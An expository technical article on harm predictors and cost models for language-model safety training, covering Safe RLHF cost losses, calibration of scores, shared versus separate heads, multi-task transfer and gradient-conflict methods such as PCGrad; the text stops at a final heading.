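# Shared representations in harm predictors: when they improve and when they distort safety cost estimates

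## Cost models, harm predictors and shared layers

A harm predictor is a learned model, or part of one, that scores text for some kind of harm, such as incitement to violence or disclosure of private data. Developers of language models use these scores to block requests or responses that score too high, and to steer a model away from harmful responses during training. Most current predictors start from a pretrained language model, whose layers already turn text into features useful for many tasks, so predictors for different harms can use the same layers. Sharing layers saves computation, but it can make the scores either better or worse.

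A developer with labels for ten kinds of harm could train ten models, one model with ten outputs, or one model with a single output for harm in general. The choice affects more than accuracy, because a training procedure may treat the scores as measurements and keep their average below a fixed limit. A predictor can rank responses well and still give scores that are too high or too low, which can make that average wrong.

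The list of harms usually comes from a published taxonomy. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 265,000 question–answer pairs, distinguishes 19 categories of harm, from economic crime to animal abuse, and three levels of severity. Some categories overlap heavily, such as economic crime and white-collar crime, whose labels have a correlation of 0.55, but most pairs have low or negative correlations.

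### Learning a score from pairs of responses

The scores used in training descend from the reward model, a learned model that scores how good a response is. Its usual training data are comparisons: an annotator sees a prompt x with two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability of that choice:

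P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of zero between the scores means an even chance. A gap of 2 means that annotators should prefer the first response about 88% of the time. Training minimises the loss

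L_R = −E[ log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ]

where E is the average over the labelled pairs and y₁ is now always the response that the annotator preferred.

This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any constant to both scores, even a different one for each prompt, therefore leaves the fit unchanged. Scores of 2 and 0 fit as well as scores of 102 and 100. This does not matter for ranking responses to one prompt, but it rules out a limit that has to mean the same thing on every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant with a small penalty that centres each pair of scores on zero. Zero would be the wrong centre for a harm score, because two dangerous responses to the same prompt would still end up on either side of it. With labels on single responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic",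 adding a constant to the scores changes the fit, so the problem does not arise.

### The cost model of Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined the two kinds of label. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a language model against a reward model.) Their annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 harm categories. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings went into a reward model with the loss above. The harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe marks went into a cost model c, whose score rises with the harmfulness of a response:

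L_C = −E[ log σ( c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂) ) ] − E[ log σ( s₁·c(x, y₁) ) + log σ( s₂·c(x, y₂) ) ]

In this formula, y₁ is the more harmful response and y₂ the less harmful one, and s is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The pairwise term is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with "more harmful" in place of "preferred". The classification term is small when unsafe responses have positive scores and safe ones have negative scores.

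The classification term fixes zero as the border between safe and unsafe. Adding 100 to both scores of a pair leaves the pairwise term unchanged, but a safe response that moves from −3 to +97 then contributes about 97 to the loss instead of 0.05. Dai and colleagues explain the term with an imaginary response y₀ that lies exactly on the border and has a cost of zero. The expression log σ(s·c(x, y)) is then the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of a comparison between y and y₀, and responses to different prompts become comparable because they share a reference point. If annotators would call a response unsafe with probability p, the classification term on its own is lowest at c = log( p / (1 − p) ), which is zero when p is one half.

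There is some evidence that the border between safe and unsafe falls where people would put it. Ji and colleagues had annotators grade the safety of responses, counting grade 3 or lower as unsafe. Their cost model's score crossed zero between grades 3 and 4. The pairwise term also helps. When Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harmfulness much less efficiently.

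The loss constrains the scale of the scores much less. If a model already ranks every training pair correctly and puts every response on the correct side of zero, doubling all its scores lowers both terms further, so no finite scale is best. In practice, disagreement among annotators stops the scores from growing without limit, but the two terms then favor different values. The classification term is lowest when a response's score equals the log-odds that it is unsafe, while the pairwise term is lowest when the gap between two scores equals the log-odds that annotators rank one response above the other. The resulting scale is a compromise that depends on label noise, the length of training and any penalty on large scores. Dai and colleagues set the weight of such a penalty to 0 in the first of their three training rounds and to 0.01 in the other two, so a unit of cost probably did not mean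 the same thing in every round.

Published scores are therefore large and widely spread. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) reports a cost of 10.63 ± 19.72 for responses from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model and −11.64 ± 10.14 for responses from a model that Dai and colleagues trained. Taken as log-odds, a score of 10.63 would mean odds of about 41,000 to 1 that the response is unsafe. The cost model that Dai and colleagues built for evaluation, using data from all three rounds, predicted the safe/unsafe label correctly 85.8% of the time. A score can thus have a sensible zero and rank responses fairly well but be poorly calibrated, meaning that its numerical value doesn't closely match the actual rate or severity of harm.

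### Training under a limit on expected cost

With a reward model and a cost model in hand, Dai and colleagues train the language model to solve a constrained problem:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

The prompts x come from a training set, the responses y come from the language model being trained, and d is the limit, which Dai and colleagues write as −d. They set the limit to 0 in the first round and to −3 afterwards, and penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting point.

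Their first formulation required every response to have a cost of at most zero. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every response. The new constraint is weaker than it may look, because an average can meet the limit even when some responses are very harmful. If 95% of responses score −5 and the other 5% are very harmful and score +20, the mean is −3.75, which satisfies a limit of −3. The scale of the scores also matters, since very negative scores on harmless responses can offset high scores on harmful ones.

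To solve the problem, training combines the two scores into one, r − λc. The multiplier λ sets how much extra reward a response needs to make up for one more unit of cost. Training raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates λ for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that draws 20 responses and returns the one with the highest combined score. At a limit of −3, λ was zero because the model met the limit without a penalty on cost. It was 0.6 at a limit of −4 and 17.4 at −4.5, and at −5 no value of λ was high enough to meet the limit.

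Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at 0.8 for a Qwen model and −4 for a Llama model of the same size, explaining that the Llama model started with a low expected cost. They also say they trained their cost models with the standard Bradley–Terry objective, which on its own would fix neither the zero point nor the scale. The two limits should not be read as levels of safety.

Some developers set no explicit limit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. For prompts from the safety set, the model's score is the reward. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines a safety score between 0 and 1 with a helpfulness score so that a fully unsafe response earns nothing, however helpful it is. Both schemes still depend on the numerical value of the safety score.

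Constrained training can handle several costs, each with its own limit and penalty weight. A developer with ten kinds of harm could set ten limits, strict for child abuse and looser for insults. This would require ten scores, each with a meaningful zero point and a usable scale. Dai and colleagues used one score for all 14 of their categories, so their annotators' rankings implicitly determined how much, for example, a privacy violation counted relative to an incitement to violence.

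### Degrees of sharing

A neural predictor has two parts. The backbone is the large body of layers, usually a pretrained language model, that turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, the features. The head is the small output layer that turns the features into one score. For harm number k, a linear head computes

cₖ(x, y) = wₖ · f(x, y; θ) + bₖ

where f is the backbone, θ stands for its parameters, and wₖ and bₖ are the weights and the offset of the head. The two parts differ enormously in size. The features of Llama-3 8B have 4,096 entries, so ten linear heads add about 41,000 parameters to a backbone of 8 billion.

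The developer's options form a scale, from nothing in common to everything in common:

| Arrangement | What the predictors have in common | Parameters that several harms' labels train | Large models to run per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, different pretrained parents | No weights | None | 10 |
| Separate models, one pretrained parent | Starting weights | None | 10 |
| Frozen backbone, trained heads | The whole backbone | None | 1 |
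| Jointly trained backbone with heads | The whole backbone | The backbone | 1 |
| One score for all harms | Backbone and head | All | 1 |

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) is close to the top row. Its helpfulness predictor starts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its safety predictor starts from the 8-billion-parameter one, and each has its own dataset. The two Llama models still belong to the same family and were presumably trained on much of the same text.

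The reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues belong in the second row. Both began as copies of LLaMA-7B with the last layer replaced by a fresh one, and from then on neither model's labels affected the other's weights. Even so, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are not fully independent. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models of almost equal accuracy on held-out data. They then used one reward model to pick the best of several responses and scored its picks with the others. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave the picks markedly higher scores than reward models from other runs did, which suggests that part of the error came from the pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models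 built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in the values they favour, even when trained on the same preference data.

When the backbone is frozen, training changes only the heads. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, saved the features of a finished Llama-3 8B reward model to disk and fitted 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, by ordinary linear regression on a CPU. These heads cannot interfere with one another through training. The total loss is a sum with one term per head, and the weights wₖ appear only in the term for harm k. The shared parameters θ appear in every term but stay fixed, so each head ends up the same as if it had been trained alone.

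For the same reason, no head can gain from another head's labels. Every head also depends on what the features contain. If the backbone represents a threat and a news report about a threat in the same way, no linear head can tell them apart, and all ten may misjudge the same texts. Larger heads help somewhat. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores the quality of research questions, put a small transformer on top of a frozen language model for each objective and found that this worked better than a simpler head.

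The guarantee covers only the stage in which the backbone is frozen. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first tuned a whole vision-language model to judge images, requests and responses across 15 harm categories. They then froze it and trained light heads to predict risk level and harm category. Any effect the categories had on each other during the first stage remains in the features the heads use.

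Training a multi-head model jointly also updates θ, using the sum of the gradients from all the heads. Labels for one harm can therefore improve or degrade the features used to predict another. *Pragma-VL* (2026) trains a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head jointly with their backbone, then freezes all three and trains another head to combine the two scores. A model with a single score also shares its output weights across all harms.

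*Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the last two arrangements, using a Llama 3.1 8B backbone with either ten heads, one per safety rule, or a single Bradley–Terry score. On the safety tasks of RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, the plain average of the ten heads was right 85.5% of the time and the single score 82.7%, both from the same starting weights. The whole gain came from harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.4%; the ten heads did no better on the other four tasks. Starting weights mattered far more, since a single score trained from a different starting point reached only 66.6%. The heads also learned from a larger language model's ratings on each rule, while the single score learned only from preferences between pairs,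 so the richer labels may account for the gain. Li and colleagues did not train ten separate models on the same ratings, which would have shown what the shared backbone itself contributes.

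## When training on several harms helps and when it hurts

To find out whether a shared backbone helps a harm predictor, a developer has to train the same predictor alone and compare the two.

### Positive and negative transfer

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, define transfer between a source task, which contributes extra labels, and a target task, whose predictor may gain or lose from them. With several sources, the definition becomes

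transfer to harm k = E(k alone) − E(k with the others)

where E is the error of the predictor for harm k on held-out data. Transfer is positive when the difference is above zero and negative when it is below. It also has a direction: labels for threats may improve a harassment predictor while labels for harassment make the threat predictor worse.

An average over tasks can hide such losses. When Wu, Zhang and Ré trained a text classifier on six tasks at once, average accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.1%, but accuracy at recognising question types fell from 85.7% to 78.7%. *Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST* (2026) reports a similar split among four fusion plasma monitoring tasks. The ten best models from ordinary joint training all fell below the single-task baseline on one task and beat it on another. When training also used guidance from a teacher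 model, all ten beat the baselines on every task, so the four tasks were compatible.

Whether joint training helps also depends on how error is measured. In *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025), a study of drug-target interaction prediction, joint training improved 137 tasks by one common measure of ranking quality but only 94 by another that puts more weight on precision. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so a developer who uses the scores' numerical values in a safety constraint should also measure transfer in squared error or calibration.

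Transfer can even help in one part of a task and hurt in another. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained a network to rank pneumonia patients by their risk of dying and counted the deaths among those it ranked safest. Adding a second output, trained to predict death directly, lowered the death rate in the safest tenth by 10.8% but raised it in the safest half by 1.9%, an increase too small to be statistically significant.

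### The choice of baseline

Suppose a developer wants to predict ten harms using a backbone of 8 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of transfer, the developer can compare the shared model with ten separate 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on the same texts but with labels for only one harm. Any difference then comes from the other harms' labels. However, the separate models together have ten times as many parameters and take ten times as much compute to run.

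Caruana kept the data equal in this way in an experiment with simulated road images. The main task was to predict the steering direction, and the eight extra tasks included finding the edges of the road. Caruana trained single-task networks of four sizes for comparison. The shared network's steering error was 16% lower than that of the best single-task size and 28% lower than the single-task average. On one extra task, predicting the brightness of the roadside, the shared network matched the single-task average but was 2.7% worse than the best size, so a comparison with a poorly tuned baseline can miss negative transfer.

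Comparing joint and single-task training with equal data for a given harm leaves out the cost of labeling the other harms. A developer who pays for 1,000 labels on each of ten harms could have bought 10,000 labels for one of them, and positive transfer does not show which purchase is better. In a later test on the pneumonia data, Caruana found that single-task learning needed about 50% more patients to match joint learning. The extra tasks were laboratory results that the hospitals had already recorded, so they cost nothing to label, but labels for additional harms are rarely free.

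A second baseline fixes the total number of parameters, so the shared model is compared with ten models of 0.8 billion parameters each. If every response needs all ten scores, the small models together also take as much compute to run as the shared one. The two baselines differ for adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen backbone. Ten adapters barely increase the parameter count, but each response has to pass through the backbone ten times, once per adapter.

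*CRLoMTL* (Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues, 2026) counts trained parameters instead. Its method trains an adapter for each vision task and merges the adapters into one. It beat single-task baselines by up to 2.77%, 5.03% and 3.50% on three image benchmarks while training a small fraction of the parameters. The gain does not measure transfer alone, because the method changes both the sharing and the training procedure.

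A shared model can show negative transfer and still be the sensible choice. It may do slightly worse than ten full-sized models but much better than ten small ones that together use the same compute.

### Pooling two harms

A small calculation shows how the amount of data and the difference between harms determine whether training on several harms helps or hurts. Annotators grade the severity of texts for two harms, and the developer wants to estimate the average severity of each. The true averages differ by δ, and each grade equals its harm's true average plus random noise with variance σ². The rare harm has n₁ grades and the common one has n₂.

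If the developer estimates each average from its own grades, the expected squared errors are σ²/n₁ and σ²/n₂. The alternative is to pool all N = n₁ + n₂ grades and use their mean for both harms, which gives

rare harm: σ²/N + (n₂/N)²δ²

common harm: σ²/N + (n₁/N)²δ²

The term σ²/N is noise, which shrinks as grades accumulate. The other term is bias, because the mean moves towards the other harm in proportion to that harm's share of the grades. Pooling helps the rare harm when

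σ²/N + (n₂/N)²δ² < σ²/n₁

Moving σ²/N to the right leaves σ²n₂/(n₁N) there, and dividing both sides by (n₂/N)² gives

δ² < σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The condition stays the same if the two harms are swapped, so pooling either lowers the error for both or raises it for both. Its right-hand side is the variance of the gap between the two separately estimated averages. Pooling therefore helps as long as the true gap is smaller than the standard error of the developer's estimate of it. A gap that small is hard to detect from the grades, so it is difficult to tell from the same data whether pooling is safe.

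With σ² = 1, n₁ = 50 and n₂ = 5,000, the break-even gap is about 0.142. The separate estimates have errors of 0.02 for the rare harm and 0.0002 for the common one.

| True gap δ | Rare harm, pooled | Common harm, pooled | Rare harm, best partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.000198 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.000199 | 0.0068 |
| 0.142 | 0.020 | 0.000200 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.088 | 0.000207 | 0.016 |

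Pooling halves the rare harm's error at a gap of 0.1 and more than quadruples it at 0.3, while the common harm's error barely changes. The common harm supplies 99% of the grades, so the pooled mean is almost the same as the common harm's own mean, and pooling mainly affects the estimate for the rare harm. At a gap of 0.3, the rare harm's error is nearly all bias. If the rare harm is the more severe one, the pooled estimate is about 0.3 too low, and collecting more grades in the same proportions won't correct it.

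The last column of the table shows a compromise, a weighted average of the two separate means. The weight on the common harm's mean that minimises the rare harm's error is

w = (σ²/n₁) / (σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂ + δ²)

which is 66% at a gap of 0.1 and 18% at 0.3. With this weight the rare harm never does worse than it would alone. The formula requires δ, however, and the developer has only a noisy estimate of it.

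### What separate heads keep apart

Giving each harm its own head relaxes full pooling. Each head has its own offset, which in the example would settle at that harm's average. This removes the bias but also the gain from pooling, since the rare harm's offset is again estimated from only its 50 grades.

Heads can still share features learned from the text. Suppose severity rises with some feature, such as how specific a threat is, and each harm has its own slope. A model with separate offsets and one common slope has the same trade-off as before, with the gap between the slopes in place of δ. If the feature has variance s² in both datasets, sharing the slope helps when the squared gap is below (σ²/s²)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Giving each head its own slope also removes the bias from the common slope, and then the harms share only the feature itself.

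Giving each head separate parameters protects it from the other harms' training, but may reduce what it gains from their data. The protection is incomplete if the shared backbone is also trained, because the common harm's labels still dominate its features. For example, predicting a rare privacy harm may depend on distinguishing a home address from a business address. If that distinction doesn't help predict the common harm, the backbone may lose it, and no head can then restore it.

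### The statistical case for sharing

The argument for joint training depends on the tasks sharing useful features. Caruana describes two ways that training on both tasks can then improve learning. If the noise in the two tasks' labels is independent, the network can average over both sets of labels and learn a shared feature more accurately. A feature may also be easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from another, so the network can learn it from the first and use it for the second.

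To check that the gain came from the content of the extra labels, Caruana shuffled them among the training examples. This kept the network's outputs and the distribution of labels the same but made the extra labels unrelated to the inputs. Performance dropped to about the single-task level. The same test is easy to run on a multi-head harm predictor. If a head does equally well when trained with the other harms' labels shuffled, the content of those labels did not improve it.

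The next assumption is that each task has few labels. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, proved an upper bound on the number of labels that each task needs when T tasks learn their features together. If the network that computes the features has W weights and passes K features to each head, the bound grows in proportion to

K + W/T

Each task needs enough labels to learn its own head, but the labels needed to learn the shared features are divided among the tasks. With K = 100 and W = 100,000, the expression is 100,100 for one task, 10,100 for ten and 1,100 for a hundred. These numbers show proportions, not actual label counts. If the features are already fixed, as in a frozen backbone, W is zero and adding tasks doesn't reduce the number of labels each one needs.

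Baxter assumes that every task has its own independent examples. But harm datasets often put many labels on the same text, as PKU-SafeRLHF does with its 19 categories. Nineteen labels on one text cover less variety than nineteen texts with one label each, so the reduction in examples needed per task may be smaller than the formula predicts.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, split the error into two parts. The error from finding the shared features falls as either tasks or labels per task are added, while the error from fitting each head falls only with more labels per task. Sharing most clearly helps when each task has many more labels than there are shared features but far fewer than the input has dimensions. For example, with 10 shared features, 400 labels per task and 4,000 input dimensions, 400 labels are plenty to fit each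 head once the right features are known. But a broad class of methods that learn each task alone will misclassify at least 29% of cases, with 95% confidence, on simple yes/no tasks in which a plane separates the two classes.

However, finding those features can require many tasks. For features meant to serve new tasks, Maurer and colleagues call a number of tasks T far above K²d a safe choice, where d is the number of dimensions. In this example K²d is 400,000, far more than the ten tasks available to a developer with ten harms. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and far fewer tasks can be enough in practice. Baxter recalls an experiment in which features learned from 400 Japanese characters worked for about 2,600 new ones, although the network had several hundred thousand parameters and, in theory, the number of tasks needed is proportional to the number of parameters.

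A harm predictor's backbone has already learned features from a vast amount of text during pretraining, which weakens the case for learning them again from harm labels. Maurer and colleagues conclude that joint learning is not worth the computation if the data already have about as few dimensions as the shared features. A good pretrained backbone may come close to meeting this condition, in which case training on ten harms together would add little to training on each one separately.

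Both sets of bounds apply to the average error across tasks. Baxter notes that results on some tasks can be very bad even when the average is good. For example, a model that predicts ten harms with an average error of 2% could have an error of 10% on two of them and none on the other eight. Caruana adds that the bounds available in 1997 were too loose to guarantee that extra tasks help. He also constructed artificial problems in which adding tasks made performance worse.

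### Enough capacity, but not too much

The shared part must be large enough to serve every task, but Wu, Zhang and Ré show that it can also be too large for transfer. In their simplest model, each task is a linear regression, which needs one direction in the input space, and the shared layer can hold r directions. If r is at least the number of tasks, the layer can store every task's best direction, and each head can pick out its own. Joint training then gives the same solutions as separate training, so no transfer takes place. If r is smaller, the tasks have to share directions, which can help or hurt.

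Their text-classification experiment fits this account. The best shared layer had 100 units, while the best layers of the six separate models had 1,205 in total. Caruana, by contrast, reports that performance often drops when the shared layer is much smaller than the separate layers combined, and that shared networks larger than all the separate networks combined still outperformed them.

The two results can be reconciled because they cover different settings. The proof describes a linear model at the exact minimum of its loss. Caruana trained nonlinear networks and stopped early, so labels from one task could still influence the features of another even when the network had enough capacity to represent them separately. Fine-tuning a language model is more like Caruana's setting. A backbone with 4,096 features has far more than ten harms need, but low learning rates, early stopping and low-rank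 adapters all limit how much the features can change. The number of features alone is therefore a poor guide to whether transfer will occur.

### Tasks that agree on different data

Two tasks can depend on the same features in nearly the same way and still interfere, because their data vary along different directions. Suppose that harassment and privacy violations both become more severe when a text identifies a real person. If every text in the harassment dataset identifies someone, the model cannot learn from that dataset how much this adds to the severity.

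Wu, Zhang and Ré tested this with artificial regression tasks whose true weights were almost parallel (cosine about 0.96). Training on a source task improved performance on the target task when the inputs of both varied along the same directions. When the source had the same weights but its inputs varied along other directions, training on it hurt performance on the target if the source had few examples and improved it once there were many.

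They also prove a guarantee for two linear tasks. Let c be the sine of the angle between the tasks' true weights, multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the target's inputs spread over different directions. With enough source data, the relative error in the target's weights is at most about 6c, plus a term for label noise. The guarantee is loose. If the inputs spread ten times as far in one direction as in another, an angle of one degree gives c ≈ 0.17 and a limit of about 105%, which is worse than the 100% error from setting all the weights to zero. The theorem identifies the angle, the spread of the inputs and the amount of source data as the factors that matter, but a developer can't use it to decide which harms to combine.

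### Finding the cause of a drop

Negative transfer, where training on several harms together lowers performance, can have different causes. Two harms may need incompatible features, in which case the obvious remedy is to separate the harms. The backbone may also be too small, the datasets may differ greatly in size, or the labels may be inconsistent. Each of these problems has its own remedy, and a developer can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

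When two tasks look incompatible only because their shared layer is too narrow, widening the layer removes the conflict. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, trained a small network on pairs of tasks, varying the width of its shared layer and using 100 random seeds per width. In the hardest pair, average training accuracy was 76% on both tasks at width 2, 88% and 86% at width 3, and 98% on both at width 4. From width 7 on, the fit was perfect.

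Imbalance between datasets was the main cause of the losses in a controlled study of metal alloys. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, compared three separate networks with one shared network on 54,028 alloys: 52,388 with a measured electrical resistivity, 800 with a measured hardness and 840 marked as able or unable to form a glass. Each arrangement ran with five random seeds. The results, where R² is the share of variation that the predictions explain, were:

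| Measure | Separate networks | Shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Resistivity, R² | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| Hardness, R² | 0.832 | 0.724 |
| Glass formation, share of glass formers found | 0.617 | 0.670 |
| Glass formation, ranking quality (AUC) | 0.923 | 0.905 |

A lack of parameters does not explain the losses, since the shared network had about 44,000 weights, going by the layer sizes, and the three separate ones had about 33,000 in total. The apparent gain in predicting glass formation is doubtful, because the shared network found more of the glass-forming alloys but ranked the alloys slightly less well, which suggests that its scores had shifted upwards. A harm predictor with the same shift would catch more harmful texts but also flag more harmless ones.

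Kang then kept the tasks and the shared network the same and varied only the number of resistivity samples. Hardness R² rose from 0.830 with 1,000 samples to 0.866 with 5,000, then fell to 0.845 with 10,000, 0.756 with 25,000 and 0.668 with all 52,388.

Whether the peak of 0.866 counts as positive transfer depends on the baseline. It is higher than the separate network's 0.832 in the main comparison, but a network trained on hardness alone scored 0.868 in another of Kang's experiments. In that experiment, Kang also trained a backbone on resistivity, froze it and fitted a hardness head, which scored 0.860. Features learned for resistivity therefore predicted hardness almost as well as features learned for hardness, and the large loss arose when the two tasks were trained together.

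Giving the small dataset more weight did not solve the problem. Kang multiplied the hardness loss by 65 to offset the difference in dataset size, and reports that this made training unstable. The batch size may explain the instability, because a random batch of 32 samples has about a 62% chance of containing no hardness labels. When a batch does contain one, its error is multiplied by 65. Rare harms would cause the same difficulty in a mixed training set.

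Timing can cause a similar loss. According to Caruana, tasks trained together reach their best performance at different times, and one that has started to overfit can make others overfit too. A developer who saves only one version of the model may therefore see a drop in performance that saving a separate version for each harm would avoid.

The effect of inconsistent labels is harder to identify because it depends on the kind of error. Independent errors mostly average out, although a task with very noisy labels still harms a clean one. Wu, Zhang and Ré tested ten pairs of diagnoses from a set of chest X-rays, replacing 20% of the labels for one diagnosis in each pair with random ones. Weighting the tasks by how well their labels fitted a common pattern raised the average ranking-quality score by 1.0 percentage point over equal weights.

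Collecting more labels under the same guidelines does not remove systematic disagreement between annotators. If the annotators for one harm count satire as harmful and those for another do not, a shared score is trained on contradictory labels for similar texts, and the difference acts like the gap δ in the pooling example. A developer can measure this difference by having both teams grade the same sample of texts for the same harm.

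## Conflicting gradients

When several heads train a backbone together, each head's loss has a gradient, which measures how fast that loss rises as each shared parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the sum of these gradients. The gradients conflict when, for example, increasing a shared weight lowers the loss on harassment but raises the loss on privacy violations. Many researchers have blamed negative transfer on such conflicts and have designed training methods to remove them. In comparisons since 2022, these methods have seldom beaten a weighted sum of the losses trained with well-chosen settings.

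### PCGrad and related methods

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two tasks' gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, that is, when their inner product is negative. Conflict can arise only in parameters that both tasks train, so freezing the backbone prevents it.

Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), changes each training step as follows:

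1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of every task's loss on the shared parameters.
2. For each task i, go through the other tasks in random order.
3. Whenever gᵢ · gⱼ is negative, replace gᵢ with gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / |gⱼ|²) gⱼ, using task j's original gradient.
4. Add up the altered gradients and pass the sum to the usual optimiser.

The replacement in step 3 removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ and keeps the part at right angles to gⱼ. A small step along the altered gᵢ then leaves task j's loss roughly unchanged. With three or more tasks, a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed, so the order of projections affects the result. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad works well only with random ordering, and cites this as a hint that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

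Three other methods often appear in the same comparisons. GradNorm adjusts each task's loss weight during training, based on the size of the task's gradient and how fast its loss is falling. MGDA (multiple-gradient descent algorithm) looks for a direction that lowers every task's loss at once and stops when no such direction exists. CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) searches near the average gradient for the direction that most helps whichever task would improve least.

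### When a conflict does harm

If training moves the shared parameters by −ηu, where u is the combined update and η is a small step size, task 1's loss falls by about η(g₁ · u). Task 1 therefore improves if g₁ · u is positive. The table uses g₁ = (1, 0) and two possible gradients for task 2. Its last two columns show how far each task's loss falls per unit of step size.

| g₂ | Method | Update u | Task 1 | Task 2 |
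|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | Plain sum | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (−0.5, 1) | PCGrad | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| (−2, 1) | Plain sum | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| (−2, 1) | PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The gradients conflict both when g₂ = (−0.5, 1) and when g₂ = (−2, 1). In the first case, the plain sum still improves both tasks. In the second, it makes task 1 worse. PCGrad prevents this but slows progress on task 2.

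For the plain sum, u = g₁ + g₂, so task 1 gets worse when

|g₁|² + g₁ · g₂ < 0

Writing the inner product as |g₁||g₂| cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients, and dividing by |g₁|² turns this into

|g₂| / |g₁| > 1 / |cos φ|, for φ above 90 degrees

The relative size of the gradients therefore matters as much as the angle. At 95 degrees, task 2's gradient must be more than 11.5 times as large as task 1's to make task 1 worse. At 120 degrees it must be more than twice as large, and at 180 degrees it only has to be larger. Updating with the plain sum of the gradients cannot make both tasks worse to first order, because the improvements on the two tasks add up to |g₁ + g₂|², which is never negative.

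Gradient sizes can differ greatly between harms. Suppose that a common harm supplies 99% of the training texts, as in the pooling example above, and that the average gradient per text is equally large for both harms. In the summed loss, the common harm's gradient is then 99 times as large as the rare harm's, and a training step makes the rare harm's predictor worse if the angle between the two gradients is above 90.6 degrees.

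Changing the weights of the losses changes these sizes. With g₂ = (−2, 1), both tasks improve if task 1's loss has between 2 and 2.5 times the weight of task 2's. PCGrad in effect multiplies g₁ by 3 and g₂ by 1.4, a ratio of 2.14, and basic MGDA gives a ratio of 2.33. With g₂ = (−0.5, 1), PCGrad multiplies the gradients by 1.5 and 1.4, which is almost the same as keeping the plain sum and raising the learning rate by 45%. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the tasks, with some randomness when there are more than two. A developer could instead pick fixed weights before training, and PCGrad can only do better if the right weights change from step to step.

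Yu and colleagues do not claim that conflict is harmful in itself. They blame a combination of conflict, very unequal gradient sizes and high curvature, meaning that the gradients change quickly as the parameters move. With high curvature, a full-sized step helps the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and hurts the other task more. For two tasks, they prove that one PCGrad step reaches a total loss at least as low as an ordinary step if the curvature and the step size are large enough and

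cos φ ≤ −2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²)

With g₂ = (−2, 1), the cosine is −0.89 and the bound is −0.75, so this condition holds. With g₂ = (−0.5, 1), the cosine is −0.45 and the bound is −0.99, so it fails. For gradients of unequal size, the condition is stricter than the one for harm derived above, so whenever it holds, the plain sum makes the task with the smaller gradient worse. The theorem therefore covers only severe conflicts, not every angle above 90 degrees. Yu and colleagues checked the theorem's conditions on two simulated robot tasks during the first 100 training iterations and found that they often held until the robot began to learn the second task.

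On a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad solved about 70%, while ordinary joint training solved fewer than half. Training a separate agent for each task also reached about 70% but needed about 15 million more samples. On 20 image-classification tasks, PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for independent networks.

### Comparisons with a weighted sum

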